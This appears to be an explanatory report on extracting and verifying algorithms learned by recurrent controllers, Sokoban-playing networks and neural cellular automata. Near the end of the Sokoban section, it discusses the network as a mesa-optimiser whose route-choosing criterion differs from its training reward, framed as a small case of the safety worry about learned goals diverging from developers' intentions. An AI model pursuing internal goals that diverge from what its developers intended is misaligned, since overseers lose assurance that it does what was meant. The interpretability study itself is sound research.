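### Learning from a record of actions

Papazov and colleagues address this gap with a method called differentiable exact learning. Their controllers work on the unlimited grid described earlier. The training data are action traces recorded from controllers they designed by hand. A trace lists the symbol read, the symbol written and the move at each step, but not the designed controller's internal state. They compare this to students watching a teacher at a blackboard without knowing what the teacher is thinking.

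Traces were chosen because Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every computable function from input-output examples alone. Traces avoid this barrier in principle, but they don't make learning easy in general, because no method can learn every grid controller from traces whose number and length grow only polynomially with the controller's size.

Most of their controllers have an unusually simple update. Every symbol x has three matrices:

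h' = A[x]h

write scores = B[x]h

move scores = C[x]h

The controller writes the highest-scoring symbol and makes the highest-scoring move. The update works like that of a weighted automaton, and there is no other nonlinear function. Papazov and colleagues also trained a softmax version in which every matrix column is a list of probabilities, so the hidden state is a probability distribution over a fixed number of states.

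The largest test of the approach is a trained version of the universal controller described earlier, which simulates Turing machines. It has nine symbols, 15 hidden numbers and eight moves: four directions, stopping, and jumps to three movable bookmarks. This gives

9 × 15 × (9 + 15 + 8) + 15 = 4,335

weights, including the starting state. It trained on just 75 traces from five simulated programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. In tests with 500 symbols, it made every action correctly on those five programs and on five new ones. The longest of these runs took about 15 million steps.

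Only two of nine training setups for decimal multiplication passed the strictest tests, and the softmax version couldn't fit even very small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

### Wrong controllers that fit every trace

A controller can reproduce every training trace and still have learned the wrong algorithm. Papazov and colleagues construct two such controllers. One, for binary addition, has 14 states and reproduces every trace for numbers of up to three digits. The other, for multiplication, has 38 states and does the same for numbers of up to five digits. Both stop too early on longer inputs. Even a training set with every example up to those digit limits would not distinguish them from the correct controllers, which have 11 states for addition and 32 for multiplication.

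Training seems to avoid such solutions and favour rules that keep working on longer inputs. Papazov and colleagues trained larger softmax networks, which had enough states to represent the wrong controllers. For each task, five of the six networks still passed all tests, with up to 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. Nobody has yet explained why, so we can't rely on this for a new task. Longer tests can't establish correctness in general either, because they also prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient test length for every pair of grid controllers.

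### Extraction by distance or by sharpening

Papazov and colleagues use two methods to turn the networks into finite-state machines. For the ordinary version, they run the network on its own and connect hidden vectors within a distance ε of each other. Each connected group becomes a state. If the same symbol leads from one group to several others, they merge those others. If a group contains vectors that lead to different actions for the same symbol, they halve ε and start again.

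In the every-second-signal network, for example, (0, 0) is at a distance of 1 from both forms of "armed". With ε = 1, all three vectors form one group, but a signal triggers an action only from the two "armed" vectors. Halving ε to 0.5 separates all three, and minimisation then combines the two forms of "armed".

The method leaves a combination of state and symbol undefined if it never occurs in the recorded runs. Its minimisation is stricter than the one used for the Atari machines because two states can merge only if they are defined for the same symbols. A gap in the data therefore can't make different states look the same.

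For the softmax version, Papazov and colleagues continue training for 5,000 updates with an additional penalty on every column of probabilities p:

1 − Σp²

The penalty is 0.18 for the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), about 0.02 for (0.99, 0.01), and zero only when one probability is 1. As its weight rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, the probabilities in each column concentrate increasingly on one entry. Taking the largest entry in each column then gives a machine defined for every symbol.

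| Task | States in designed controller | States by distance | States by sharpening | Last change in the distance graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 | run 4 of 100 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 | run 42 of 100 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | none | run 143 of 250 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | none | run 1,870 of 2,000 |
| Universal simulation | 15 | 44 | 28 | run 23 of 100 |

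All the extracted machines have more states than the designed ones, but they can still be correct. A controller on the grid receives only some sequences of symbols, so two machines of different sizes can behave identically on every valid input.

### Eight proofs

Papazov and colleagues prove that each of the eight extracted machines takes exactly the same actions as the designed controller on every valid input of any length. The universal machines can therefore simulate every Turing machine that uses the symbols 0, 1 and blank, on every nonempty binary input.

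The proofs divide the designed controller's work into phases. In one phase of binary addition, the controller carries a 1 to the left across blank cells. If it reads a blank, the designed and extracted controllers must both write a blank, move left and remain in the phase. If it reads a plus sign, both must keep the sign, move up and go to the next phase. Each phase requires a few such checks. For the machine extracted by distance, binary addition requires 50 checks and decimal multiplication requires 1,509.

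These checks are enough only if the phases cover everything that can happen. The proof for binary addition uses an invariant much like the one for the Python adder: after k digits of the second number, the grid holds the first number plus the value of those k digits. Together with a few facts about the positions of the other symbols, the invariant determines which symbols the controller can read in each phase.

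OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues checked them. A program also verifies the individual transitions, but the arguments that the phases cover all cases are ordinary written mathematics, so a human reader would have to find any error in them. Dafny checked the whole proof for the MIPS adder, but that proof covered only ten-bit numbers.

### From the machine back to the network

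The eight proofs concern the extracted machines. To apply one of them to the softmax network, we also need to know that the network always chooses the same actions as its machine. Papazov and colleagues prove that it does if

margin > leakage + 2 × rounding error

Leakage is the total difference between the network's hidden state and the vector that represents the machine's current state with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The margin is the smallest amount by which the correct symbol or move outscores any alternative when there is no leakage. The rounding error is the most that the computer's arithmetic can change a score, and it counts twice because the comparison involves two scores.

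Suppose the machine is in the second of three states, so its vector is (0, 1, 0), and the network's hidden state is (0.03, 0.95, 0.02). The leakage is 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.10. If the correct symbol has probability 0.9 in this state and the only alternative has 0.1, the margin is 0.8. With a rounding error of 0.001, the condition is 0.8 > 0.102, which holds, so the network writes the correct symbol. Even if the other two states strongly favoured the wrong symbol, the correct symbol would score about 0.855 and the wrong one about 0.145.

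This is a single step with a known hidden state, but the theorem requires one bound on leakage that holds at every step of every valid run. Papazov and colleagues have to assume that such a bound exists. Sharp probabilities alone don't guarantee it. After sharpening, the largest probability in every column for the arithmetic tasks was more than 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. If the correct state lost 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of probability at every step and never regained any, the leakage could exceed the margin after about 6 million steps, and adding two 5,000-digit numbers can take 50 million. Some of the lost probability may return, because different states often lead to the same next state, but this recovery would have to be proved for the particular network.

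For machines extracted by distance, the corresponding assumption is that more runs would never change the graph of states and transitions. The evidence is that the graph stopped changing during the recorded runs. This is more convincing for binary addition, where the last 96 of 100 runs added nothing, than for decimal multiplication, where the graph still changed at run 1,870 of 2,000.

Both assumptions therefore rest only on tests. They also depend on how the computer does the arithmetic, since the same multiplications can give slightly different results when done in a different order. An engineer who wants the full guarantee can avoid relying on these assumptions by running the extracted machine instead of the network.

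### Is this a route to provably safe AI?

Michaud and colleagues see extraction as a step towards provably safe AI, their ultimate goal in the MIPS paper. One of them, Max Tegmark, wrote *Provably safe systems: The only path to controllable AGI* with Omohundro in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. They argue in the MIPS paper that without a formal proof, developers can never be certain that a model does what they intended. Programs are easier to prove things about than neural networks, so developers could let training discover an algorithm, extract it as code, and prove that the code is correct.

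MIPS extracted 32 programs without human inspection. Michaud and colleagues present this as a reply to the common objections that neural networks are too messy for formal verification and that turning them into code takes too much human work, but the networks were small. Papazov and colleagues used a larger network, which performed decimal multiplication and had 162,108 weights. They used a language model for the proofs, which suggests that writing proofs may not remain the main obstacle. However, they had designed the task, the network and the training data to suit extraction. Neither result shows that the method would work on a large network trained for another purpose.

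Deciding what to prove may be more difficult. Everyone agrees on what addition means, and Papazov and colleagues had a finished controller for every task before training began. No such reference exists for a system that gives medical advice or drives a car, and nobody can write down a complete definition of safe behaviour. Partial guarantees may still be useful. For example, the earlier proof that the every-second-signal controller never acts on two successive signals didn't require specifying everything else the controller should do. But such a guarantee covers only the chosen property, so a system can satisfy it and still cause harm in some other way.

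As with the model checkers in the previous section, a guarantee about consequences depends on a correct description of the environment. This description is easy to write for the symbolic grid, because the rules of the grid are part of the definition. For a robot, it would have to include friction, worn parts and the behaviour of nearby people. One can still defend formal methods here because a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can monitor them and stop the robot when one fails.

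The extracted program might also perform worse than the network. For arithmetic, the programs are at least as good, but the Breakout player lost about half its score when its memory became discrete. If that is typical of complicated tasks, developers would have to choose between a strong controller without a proof and a weaker one with a proof. The evidence so far supports writing the extracted rule as code and proving it correct for small controllers with exact specifications. For general AI systems, this remains a research proposal, and these experiments fall far short of showing that it is the only path.

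## What can be learned from a controller that is only partly decoded?

Researchers may recover only some components of the transition function from a large network trained without extraction in mind. One of the most detailed partial extractions is of a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, an agent on a grid has to push boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. The levels used here have four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge.

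The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They wanted to see whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure, so they combined general-purpose components and trained them by trial and error.

A convolutional LSTM (ConvLSTM) is an LSTM whose memory has the shape of a grid. In the DRC, each layer stores 32 channels for every square of the game. A square's update depends on its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and all squares use the same weights. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs them three times, called ticks, before each move. The output of the top layer goes back into the bottom layer at the next tick, so each move follows nine layers of computation. The network also feeds averages and maximums over the whole grid into the next step, which lets distant squares influence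 each other quickly. A final network with 256 hidden units computes the move from the top layer's output.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC(3,3) with 1,285,125 weights, about 160 times as many as the original NCA. Its hidden state has 9,600 numbers, and its memory cells hold another 9,600. After two billion training steps, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels, 76.6% of medium levels and 42.8% of hard ones. When it processed the first image for six extra steps before moving, it solved 81.3% of medium levels and 49.7% of hard ones. Extra time would help a network that plans, but this result alone doesn't show how this network uses it.

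### Reading a plan with linear probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC(3,3) they had trained themselves. They guessed that the network stores, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never".

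To test this, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict such facts from the hidden state. Each probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, scores each of five possible answers by taking the dot product of those numbers with that answer's vector, and picks the answer with the highest score. A probe has only 160 weights, so it can do little planning itself. Similar probes that read the game board instead did far worse. Probes that also read the hidden state at the eight neighbouring squares did hardly any better, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

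When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows, most of the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few steps, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some examples the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

However, a probe can also find information that the network never uses, such as u − v in the every-second-signal network. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the hidden state and watched what the agent did. To insert an answer at a square, they added the probe's vector w for that answer to the square's memory g:

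g' = g + w

They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They inserted "never" along the short route and, at the first square of the long route, the direction of that route. The edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. Agent-Shortcut levels tested the agent's route, and Box-Shortcut levels tested the route of a box. Each type had 200 levels, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection.

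| Levels and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-Shortcut, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes did surprisingly well, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their results also varied widely from probe to probe. The result for boxes in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked, is therefore the clearest evidence that the network uses the stored plan.

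The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues describes a harder test, with about 24,000 positions from difficult standard levels. If p is a probe's vector for a direction and α is the score that the direction should reach, the smallest sufficient change to the hidden state h is

h' = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / |p|²

This redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of cases, but the agent in only 7.1%. Trying all three alternative directions and counting a success if any of them worked raised the figures to 82.5% and 20.7%.

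These results are compatible with the high success rates in the Agent-Shortcut levels because the two experiments tested different situations. In those levels the agent has to walk to the boxes first, and its stored path seems to matter mainly while it isn't pushing anything. The 2024 tests also included positions where the agent was pushing a box, and they changed only the current square, so the rest of the stored plan still contained the old route.

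### Why the agent walks in circles

Even this partial reading explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the circles give the network time to improve its plan. They measured the plan's quality with the F1 score, which both wrong and missing arrows lower. When a circle began, the score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. During circles it rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 otherwise.

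When the network had six extra steps to process the first image, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When each circle was replaced with the same number of steps standing still, the agent followed its original route for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. Most circles therefore seem to give the network more time to compute, although some may be accidents. Removing them as wasted moves could make the controller worse.

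### Channels that store future moves

Probes can show what a network stores, but not how it calculates it. For this, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined the weights of the DRC(3,3) from the 2024 paper. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. By looking at each of the hidden state's 96 channels, they sorted them into seven groups:

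| Group | Channels | What the channels represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | future pushes in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | future steps in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action at the agent's square | 4 | the next move |
| Next action across the grid | 4 | the next move, copied to every square |
| Entity | 8 | targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
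| No label | 21 | unknown |

The 59 path channels are the box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels. A box-right channel, for example, is active on every square from which the agent will later push a box to the right. A route is a series of neighbouring squares whose active channels each point to the next square.

This format has a problem when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate short-term channels, for moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels, for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The long-term channel stores the second box's direction until the first box has passed, and then the direction is transferred to the short-term channel.

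To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activity from the current board and the agent's future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 66% for box-movement channels and 51% for agent-movement channels. When they used only the current board, the correlations were just 21% and 13%. The channels therefore contain much more than a copy of the board, but the labels leave a good deal of their activity unexplained.

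### How paths grow, stop and compete

A kernel is the 3 × 3 block of weights through which one channel influences another. Some kernels take the image as input and start paths at the boxes, targets and agent, and others then extend those paths.

As a simplified example, suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 6. The box has to move right from squares 1 to 5. The channel for box-right starts with an activation of 1 at both ends of this route, and each update extends the path by one square from each end:

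| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one update | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the path grew only from the box, it would take four updates. Growing it from both ends is faster, and computer scientists call this bidirectional search. Corners need another type of kernel, which passes activation from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. These turning kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so paths tend to turn only where they can't continue straight.

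On their own, these kernels would extend paths through walls and past targets. Channels that mark walls and targets prevent this by adding negative values there. Negative values can also remove a path that has already formed. If the path from a box reaches a dead end, the kernels that normally extend paths backwards carry the negative value back towards the box, erasing the path square by square.

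Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making negative values positive and checking whether the neighbouring square of the path still lost activation. The change prevented this loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as competition between directions.

Each short-term direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others on the same square. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, right-then-down and down-then-right, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. Setting the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero kept both routes active.

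The agent-movement channels then copy the winning box route, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand. To push a box down, for example, the agent must be on the square above it. The same channels also extend paths from the agent to the boxes. Finally, the next-action channels pick out the agent's next move for the final network.

### Ablation, intervention and replication

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should do the most damage. Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly replaced the hidden state of selected channels with the state those channels would have had if the network had started from zero at the previous observation. The channels could still compute from recent images but lost everything older.

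| Channels without long-term memory | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Randomly choosing 37 path channels makes the comparison fair, because erasing more channels would probably do more damage whatever they held. Erasing path channels still caused about four times as much loss as erasing the same number of other channels. This result concerns memory and doesn't show that the other channels are unimportant. According to the paper's notes on individual channels, removing one entity channel changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels.

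In 10,000 game situations, the researchers also edited channels according to their labels to make the agent choose a different move. The table includes the 2024 probe results for comparison.

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
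| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Hidden state, using the box probe | 82.5% |
| Hidden state, using the agent probe | 20.7% |

The highest scores are the least surprising, because the final network reads the next action almost directly from these channels. The box-movement score is more informative about the plan, but the error margins around 86.3% and 82.5% overlap, so the labels may be no better than the probe for boxes, though they are clearly better for the agent. Any alternative move counts as a success in all these scores, so they overstate how reliably an engineer could obtain one particular move.

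Because one network could have learned an unusual solution, the researchers checked four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights, with an automatic version of the labelling. This version labels a channel if, more than 95% of the time, the channel's activation separates a square where a certain move will happen from one where it won't. All four networks had short-term and long-term path channels and similar kernels for extending paths. Most also showed the competition between directions. On the original network, the automatic labels for box and agent channels matched the manual ones with an F1 score of only 73.7%, so the exact channel counts are uncertain. The ablation and intervention scores above come from the original network.

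### Does the network search for the shortest path?

The decoded mechanism suggests that, for each box, the agent chooses the route that first connects the box and the target. This is usually the shortest route, because a shorter route needs fewer updates, so someone who only watched the agent might conclude that its rule is to choose the shortest one.

To separate them, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares and wrote both into the hidden state, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had a stronger activation when it arrived. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter route. This shows that a partial reading can predict behaviour that ordinary tests would probably miss. Because the researchers created these hidden states by hand, the experiment doesn't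 show that the network mistakenly chooses longer routes in normal play.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The 2024 paper defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. It concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't do this, partly because a probe for the value of each plan had failed. The 2025 paper argues that the activations of the path channels act as values, since they determine which paths survive. This seems reasonable for blocked paths, but these values don't include a route's length, even though training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every move.

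The 2025 paper goes further and calls the network a mesa-optimiser, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. Safety researchers worry that such a system's goals could differ from those its developers intended. The network does have a mechanism for finding routes to targets, and its criterion for choosing between routes differs from the training reward. This is a useful small example of the mismatch, but it is weak evidence about systems with broader goals because the mechanism only handles routes on a grid.

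### What remains unknown

| Part of the controller | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | the format of the plan and labels for 75 channels | the meaning of 21 channels |
| Transition function | how paths start, grow, stop and compete | the exact arithmetic of the gates and the rule for switching between boxes |
| Environment model | which square a move leads to and what blocks it | a single description of all the boxes together |
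| Output function | the channels that carry the next move | a complete formula for the final network |

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network contains a "transition model", which this report calls an environment model. The kernels that extend a path also encode where a push will take a box, so the environment model isn't a separate part of this controller. Decoding these kernels therefore reveals part of both the environment model and the transition function. The environment model is limited, however, because the network plans for each box separately instead of predicting whole boards.

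The 21 unlabelled channels probably matter to the network. The paper's list describes them as "not very useful", but its main text says that their activations are sometimes important and that the network seems to use them on harder levels. Their activity has a correlation of 40% with predictions that include future moves, compared with about 16% for predictions from the current board alone. They may therefore contain parts of the plan in a form the researchers didn't recognise.

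The description of the kernels is also idealised. The clear patterns appear when the researchers average over many kernels. The paper shows the individual kernels between box-down channels, and most of them don't match the ideal pattern. The layers also have four gates, each with its own kernels:

c' = f · c + i · j

h' = o · tanh(c')

In these two formulas, c is the memory cell, and f, i, j and o are the gates; f is the forget gate, not the whole transition function. To simplify the analysis, Taufeeque and colleagues treat the old memory cell's contribution, f · c, as a constant. Replacing the old cell values with their averages at the start of each step lowered performance by about 21%, so the simplified equations are less accurate than the network.

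The researchers list two kinds of behaviour they can't explain. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and they don't know how the network determines when to switch. Small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the agent by one square, can change which plan the network selects.

For these reasons, the account isn't a program that can play Sokoban without the network. The closest thing to a replacement comes from the 2024 paper, which replaced only the last stage, a network of about 0.8 million weights, with a formula that has 135 weights. The formula chose the same move as the original network in 77.9% of cases on medium levels, and the resulting player solved 221 of 486 levels of normal size from another collection. But the original network's three layers still produced the plan, so we can't measure the fidelity of the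 decoded update rule as we could for an extracted machine.

### Did the grid make this case easy?

The DRC's hidden state has the same layout as the game board, so a person can display a channel as a picture and lay it over the board to compare them. This isn't possible for a robot controller with 64 unordered hidden numbers. Bush and colleagues probed single squares because of this shared layout and because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends mainly on its neighbours.

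The shared weights also help. A kernel that connects all 32 channels of one layer with all 32 of another has 9,216 weights, compared with about 10 million if every square had separate connections to every other square. Once researchers understand a kernel at one square, they understand it everywhere, except for effects near the edge.

The grid also removes much of the ambiguity about the basis. The gates act on each channel separately, so we usually can't mix channels without changing what the network does. The sign of a channel is still arbitrary. For example, one of the box-down channels is most negative where a box will move down.

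The Sokoban research grew out of an earlier project, *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which decoded another grid-shaped recurrent network. That network marks dead ends and works back from them, keeping a junction open only if at least one of its branches is open. In both cases, researchers could watch the algorithm spread across the grid.

The grid layout alone didn't make the network readable. Many channels are shifted by one or two squares relative to the board, and the researchers had to find these shifts before they could interpret the pictures. The grid also doesn't explain why the network has separate channels for near and distant moves, or what the unlabelled channels do. The grid comes from convolution, which Guez and colleagues chose because it suits visual tasks, not to make the network readable. They call it a weak but common assumption.

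We can't tell how much the grid helped without a comparison, such as the same analysis of a Sokoban player whose memory is an ordinary vector. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a convolutional network without recurrent memory and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but both still use grids. Taufeeque and colleagues say a transformer or an ordinary LSTM may learn a different algorithm. The Sokoban result is therefore good evidence that researchers can partly decode a network of over a million weights when its memory is laid out like its task, but weak evidence about controllers whose memory has no such layout.

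## What can be read and changed in a neural cellular automaton?

The Sokoban network was partly readable because its memory is laid out like the game board and every square uses the same weights. A neural cellular automaton (NCA) has both properties and usually far fewer weights, so it may be easier to read. Even a short rule can be hard to understand, though, when thousands of cells repeatedly apply it to each other's results.

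A cellular automaton's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its rule is easy to read. Rule 110, an older cellular automaton that Spitznagel and Keuper use as an illustration, is an example without a neural network. Its cells form a row, each cell is 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. The whole rule is therefore a table with 2³ = 8 entries. Yet Cook proved in 2004 that such a row can carry out any computation, so no general procedure can answer every question about what the row will eventually do.

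### A goal for the grid, a rule for the cell

The designer of an NCA specifies a result for the whole grid and uses training to find a cell rule that produces it. For the growing NCA in *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, the training program starts from one seed cell, runs the grid for a random number of steps and compares the four visible channels with a target image. It then traces the error back through all the steps to adjust the weights. This procedure does not specify what a single cell should do or store.

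Different cell rules can meet the same goal. Suppose a row of four cells should show 1, 0, 1, 0, and that the cells at the ends read a fixed 0 beyond the left edge and a fixed 1 beyond the right edge. Here are two rules that work:

Left rule: x' = 1 − (left neighbour)

Right rule: x' = 1 − (right neighbour)

From any starting state, both produce the target within four steps, so comparing the final row with the target can't tell them apart. They differ when cell 2 breaks and always shows 1:

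| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left rule, cell 2 broken | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right rule, cell 2 broken | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fault spoils every cell to its right if the cells use the left rule, and the one cell to its left if they use the right rule. An engineer can't predict the effect of damage without knowing which rule the cells use.

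Richardson, Antal and colleagues (2023) cite this ambiguity in *Learning spatio-temporal patterns with Neural Cellular Automata* as a reason that inferring a rule from a pattern is much harder than running a known rule. They trained NCAs on sequences of states, including simulated chemical reactions that form spots and stripes, instead of final images. A sequence rules out more candidate rules than a final image does. For example, if the row above starts with four 0s, the left rule gives 1, 1, 1, 1 after one step and the right rule gives 1, 1, 1, 0.

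Richardson and colleagues also point out that an NCA's update has the same form as a step-by-step approximation of a differential equation. For example, the rule

x' = x + k(left − 2x + right)

approximates heat spreading along a rod. If an NCA had learned exactly this, the single number k would describe it. In general, however, the equation still contains the trained network, so writing it down doesn't make the rule readable.

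Training for textures leaves even more freedom, because the grid only has to match the general appearance of an example. *Neural Cellular Automata Model of Pattern Formation* argues that cells trained this way learn distributed, local algorithms. It bases this argument on surprising behaviour in the trained grids rather than on a reading of the cells' weights.

A matching image is also weak evidence of how the pattern will behave after the training period. In the first experiment in *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, some emoji patterns later died out, some kept growing and some were almost stable. Keeping a pool of 1,024 grids and starting many training runs from patterns the NCA had already grown taught it to maintain them. Damaging some of these patterns during training made repair more reliable. The lizard could repair itself fairly well even without training on damaged patterns,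 but other models trained with the same settings reacted differently to damage.

An NCA can also act as a closed-loop controller. In 2021, Variengien and colleagues trained one to balance a pole on a moving cart. Sensor readings enter the grid at certain cells, the local rule spreads and combines them, and other cells give an estimated value for each possible push. The training objective concerned only these output cells, so a reader would have to work out from the trained rule how the readings travel through the grid and which channels carry them.

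### A two-state machine made of 3,600 cells

*Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata* (Stovold, Kvalsund et al., 2026) describes two ways to find out what an NCA has learned. One is to derive equations from its weights, which the paper calls highly non-trivial. The other, which the paper uses, is to record the NCA's behaviour and map the states it settles into.

Stovold and colleagues' main example is an NCA that grows a green gecko. A signal from outside turns the gecko blue, and another signal turns it green again. The grid has 60 × 60 cells with 17 channels each, or 61,200 numbers. They recorded 20,000 steps, with a signal every 150 steps, and treated the complete grid at each step as a single point. They then used an autoencoder to compress each point to two numbers for plotting.

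Early in training, the plotted path led from the seed to a green gecko and then to a blue one, but not back. By epoch 4,000, the path had become a closed loop between green and blue. The loop may have been an effect of the compression, since the NCA could have been passing through a series of different green geckos that landed on the same spot in the plot, just as a spiral staircase looks like a circle from above.

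Stovold and colleagues checked this with persistent homology, a method for finding holes in the original data. As a distance r gradually increases, the method connects all points within r of each other and fills in every triangle whose corners are all connected. For twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the ring closes at r ≈ 0.52 and encloses a hole. At r ≈ 1.73, triangles cover the centre and the hole disappears. A hole that lasts over such a wide range of distances is probably real, while a short-lived one is more likely to be noise.

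The gecko data had one long-lasting loop at epochs 4,000 and 10,000, and none at epochs 1,000 and 2,000. The NCA therefore does return to the same green gecko. Seen as a whole, the grid has learned the same switch as the every-second-signal controller:

| State | No signal | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Green | stay green | turn blue |
| Blue | stay blue | turn green |

The table is a very small extraction from 61,200 numbers, and it leaves out how the gecko grows, how long a colour change takes and what happens after damage. When Stovold and colleagues set the middle of a blue gecko to zero and sent no more signals, the gecko repaired its shape but came back green. With further signals every 150 steps, the next signal arrived before the repair was complete, and the state spiralled between the two colours. The table therefore applies only to undamaged geckos and to signals that are far enough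 apart.

The topological check found the same single loop as before the damage, because a ring with a path sticking out of it still counts as a ring. It therefore did not reveal the wrong colour. To explain the colour, Stovold and colleagues mapped the directions in which the state moves. They chose points in a two-dimensional plot, reconstructed a full grid from each, ran the NCA for a few steps and plotted the result. States in the upper part moved towards green and those in the lower part towards blue. The damage had apparently pushed the blue gecko into the upper part.

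This explanation is plausible, but the map consists of grids reconstructed from just two numbers, and many of those grids may never occur in normal operation. A more convincing test would be to use the map to predict the final colour for new kinds of damage.

### What the cells contain

The results were much less clear when Stovold and colleagues treated each cell as a separate point. A plot of one million living cells from the gecko grid showed many clumps, and each cell's clump depended on its neighbours. They attribute the difference to training, which rewards simple behaviour only in the grid as a whole.

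Regular patterns can make an NCA's cell states easier to analyse. An NCA trained on an interlaced texture produced about 9 million cell states in 250 steps, but persistent homology can handle only a small sample, and a sample from the whole image showed no clear structure. When Stovold and colleagues restricted the analysis to a 20 × 20 window, they found at least two loops and an enclosed void, which suggests a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A torus fits a texture that repeats in two directions, because two coordinates that each wrap around describe a cell's place in the pattern.

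Stovold and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, a method researchers use to interpret large language models. It describes each input with a few features from a large dictionary instead of compressing it. For the gecko, the dictionary had 1,088 features for 17 channels, and each cell used only five to eight features. When they averaged these features over all living cells in a frame, the cycle between green and blue reappeared. They regard this as a link between the two levels of description, because the autoencoder's inputs were single cells. But the 17 channels include the visible colour, so averaging the raw channels might also have separated green frames from blue ones, a comparison they don't report.

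The method did not help with two other NCAs. For the interlaced texture, which used 12 channels, it found exactly 12 features and in effect returned the original channels. For an NCA with 24 channels and less regular patterns, it found only two features, both related to colour. Stovold and colleagues suggest that the number of channels explains these results, because 12 leave no room for separate features, 17 leave some, and 24 leave a surplus that is filled with redundant copies of the colour. Three models are too few to test this, especially as they also differ in their tasks.

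*Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels* (Guichard and Nichele, 2026) reports clearer results for an NCA that recognises handwritten digits. The NCA has about 9,800 weights, and each cell has 16 channels: one holds the image, ten hold the cell's scores for the digits 0 to 9, and five are hidden. In the paper's pictures, one hidden channel responds to edges and another to places where strokes cross, and both do so even when the digit is half the size. The hidden channels vary strongly across the grid, while the scores become almost uniform as the cells converge on the same digit.

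Guichard and Nichele also conclude that the hidden channels have specialised, non-overlapping roles, because the average similarity between pairs of channels is close to zero. That average doesn't establish this, since a pair with similarity 0.8 and another with −0.8 would also average zero. The labels "edges" and "crossings" are based on looking at pictures, and they don't remove a channel to see which ability the NCA loses.

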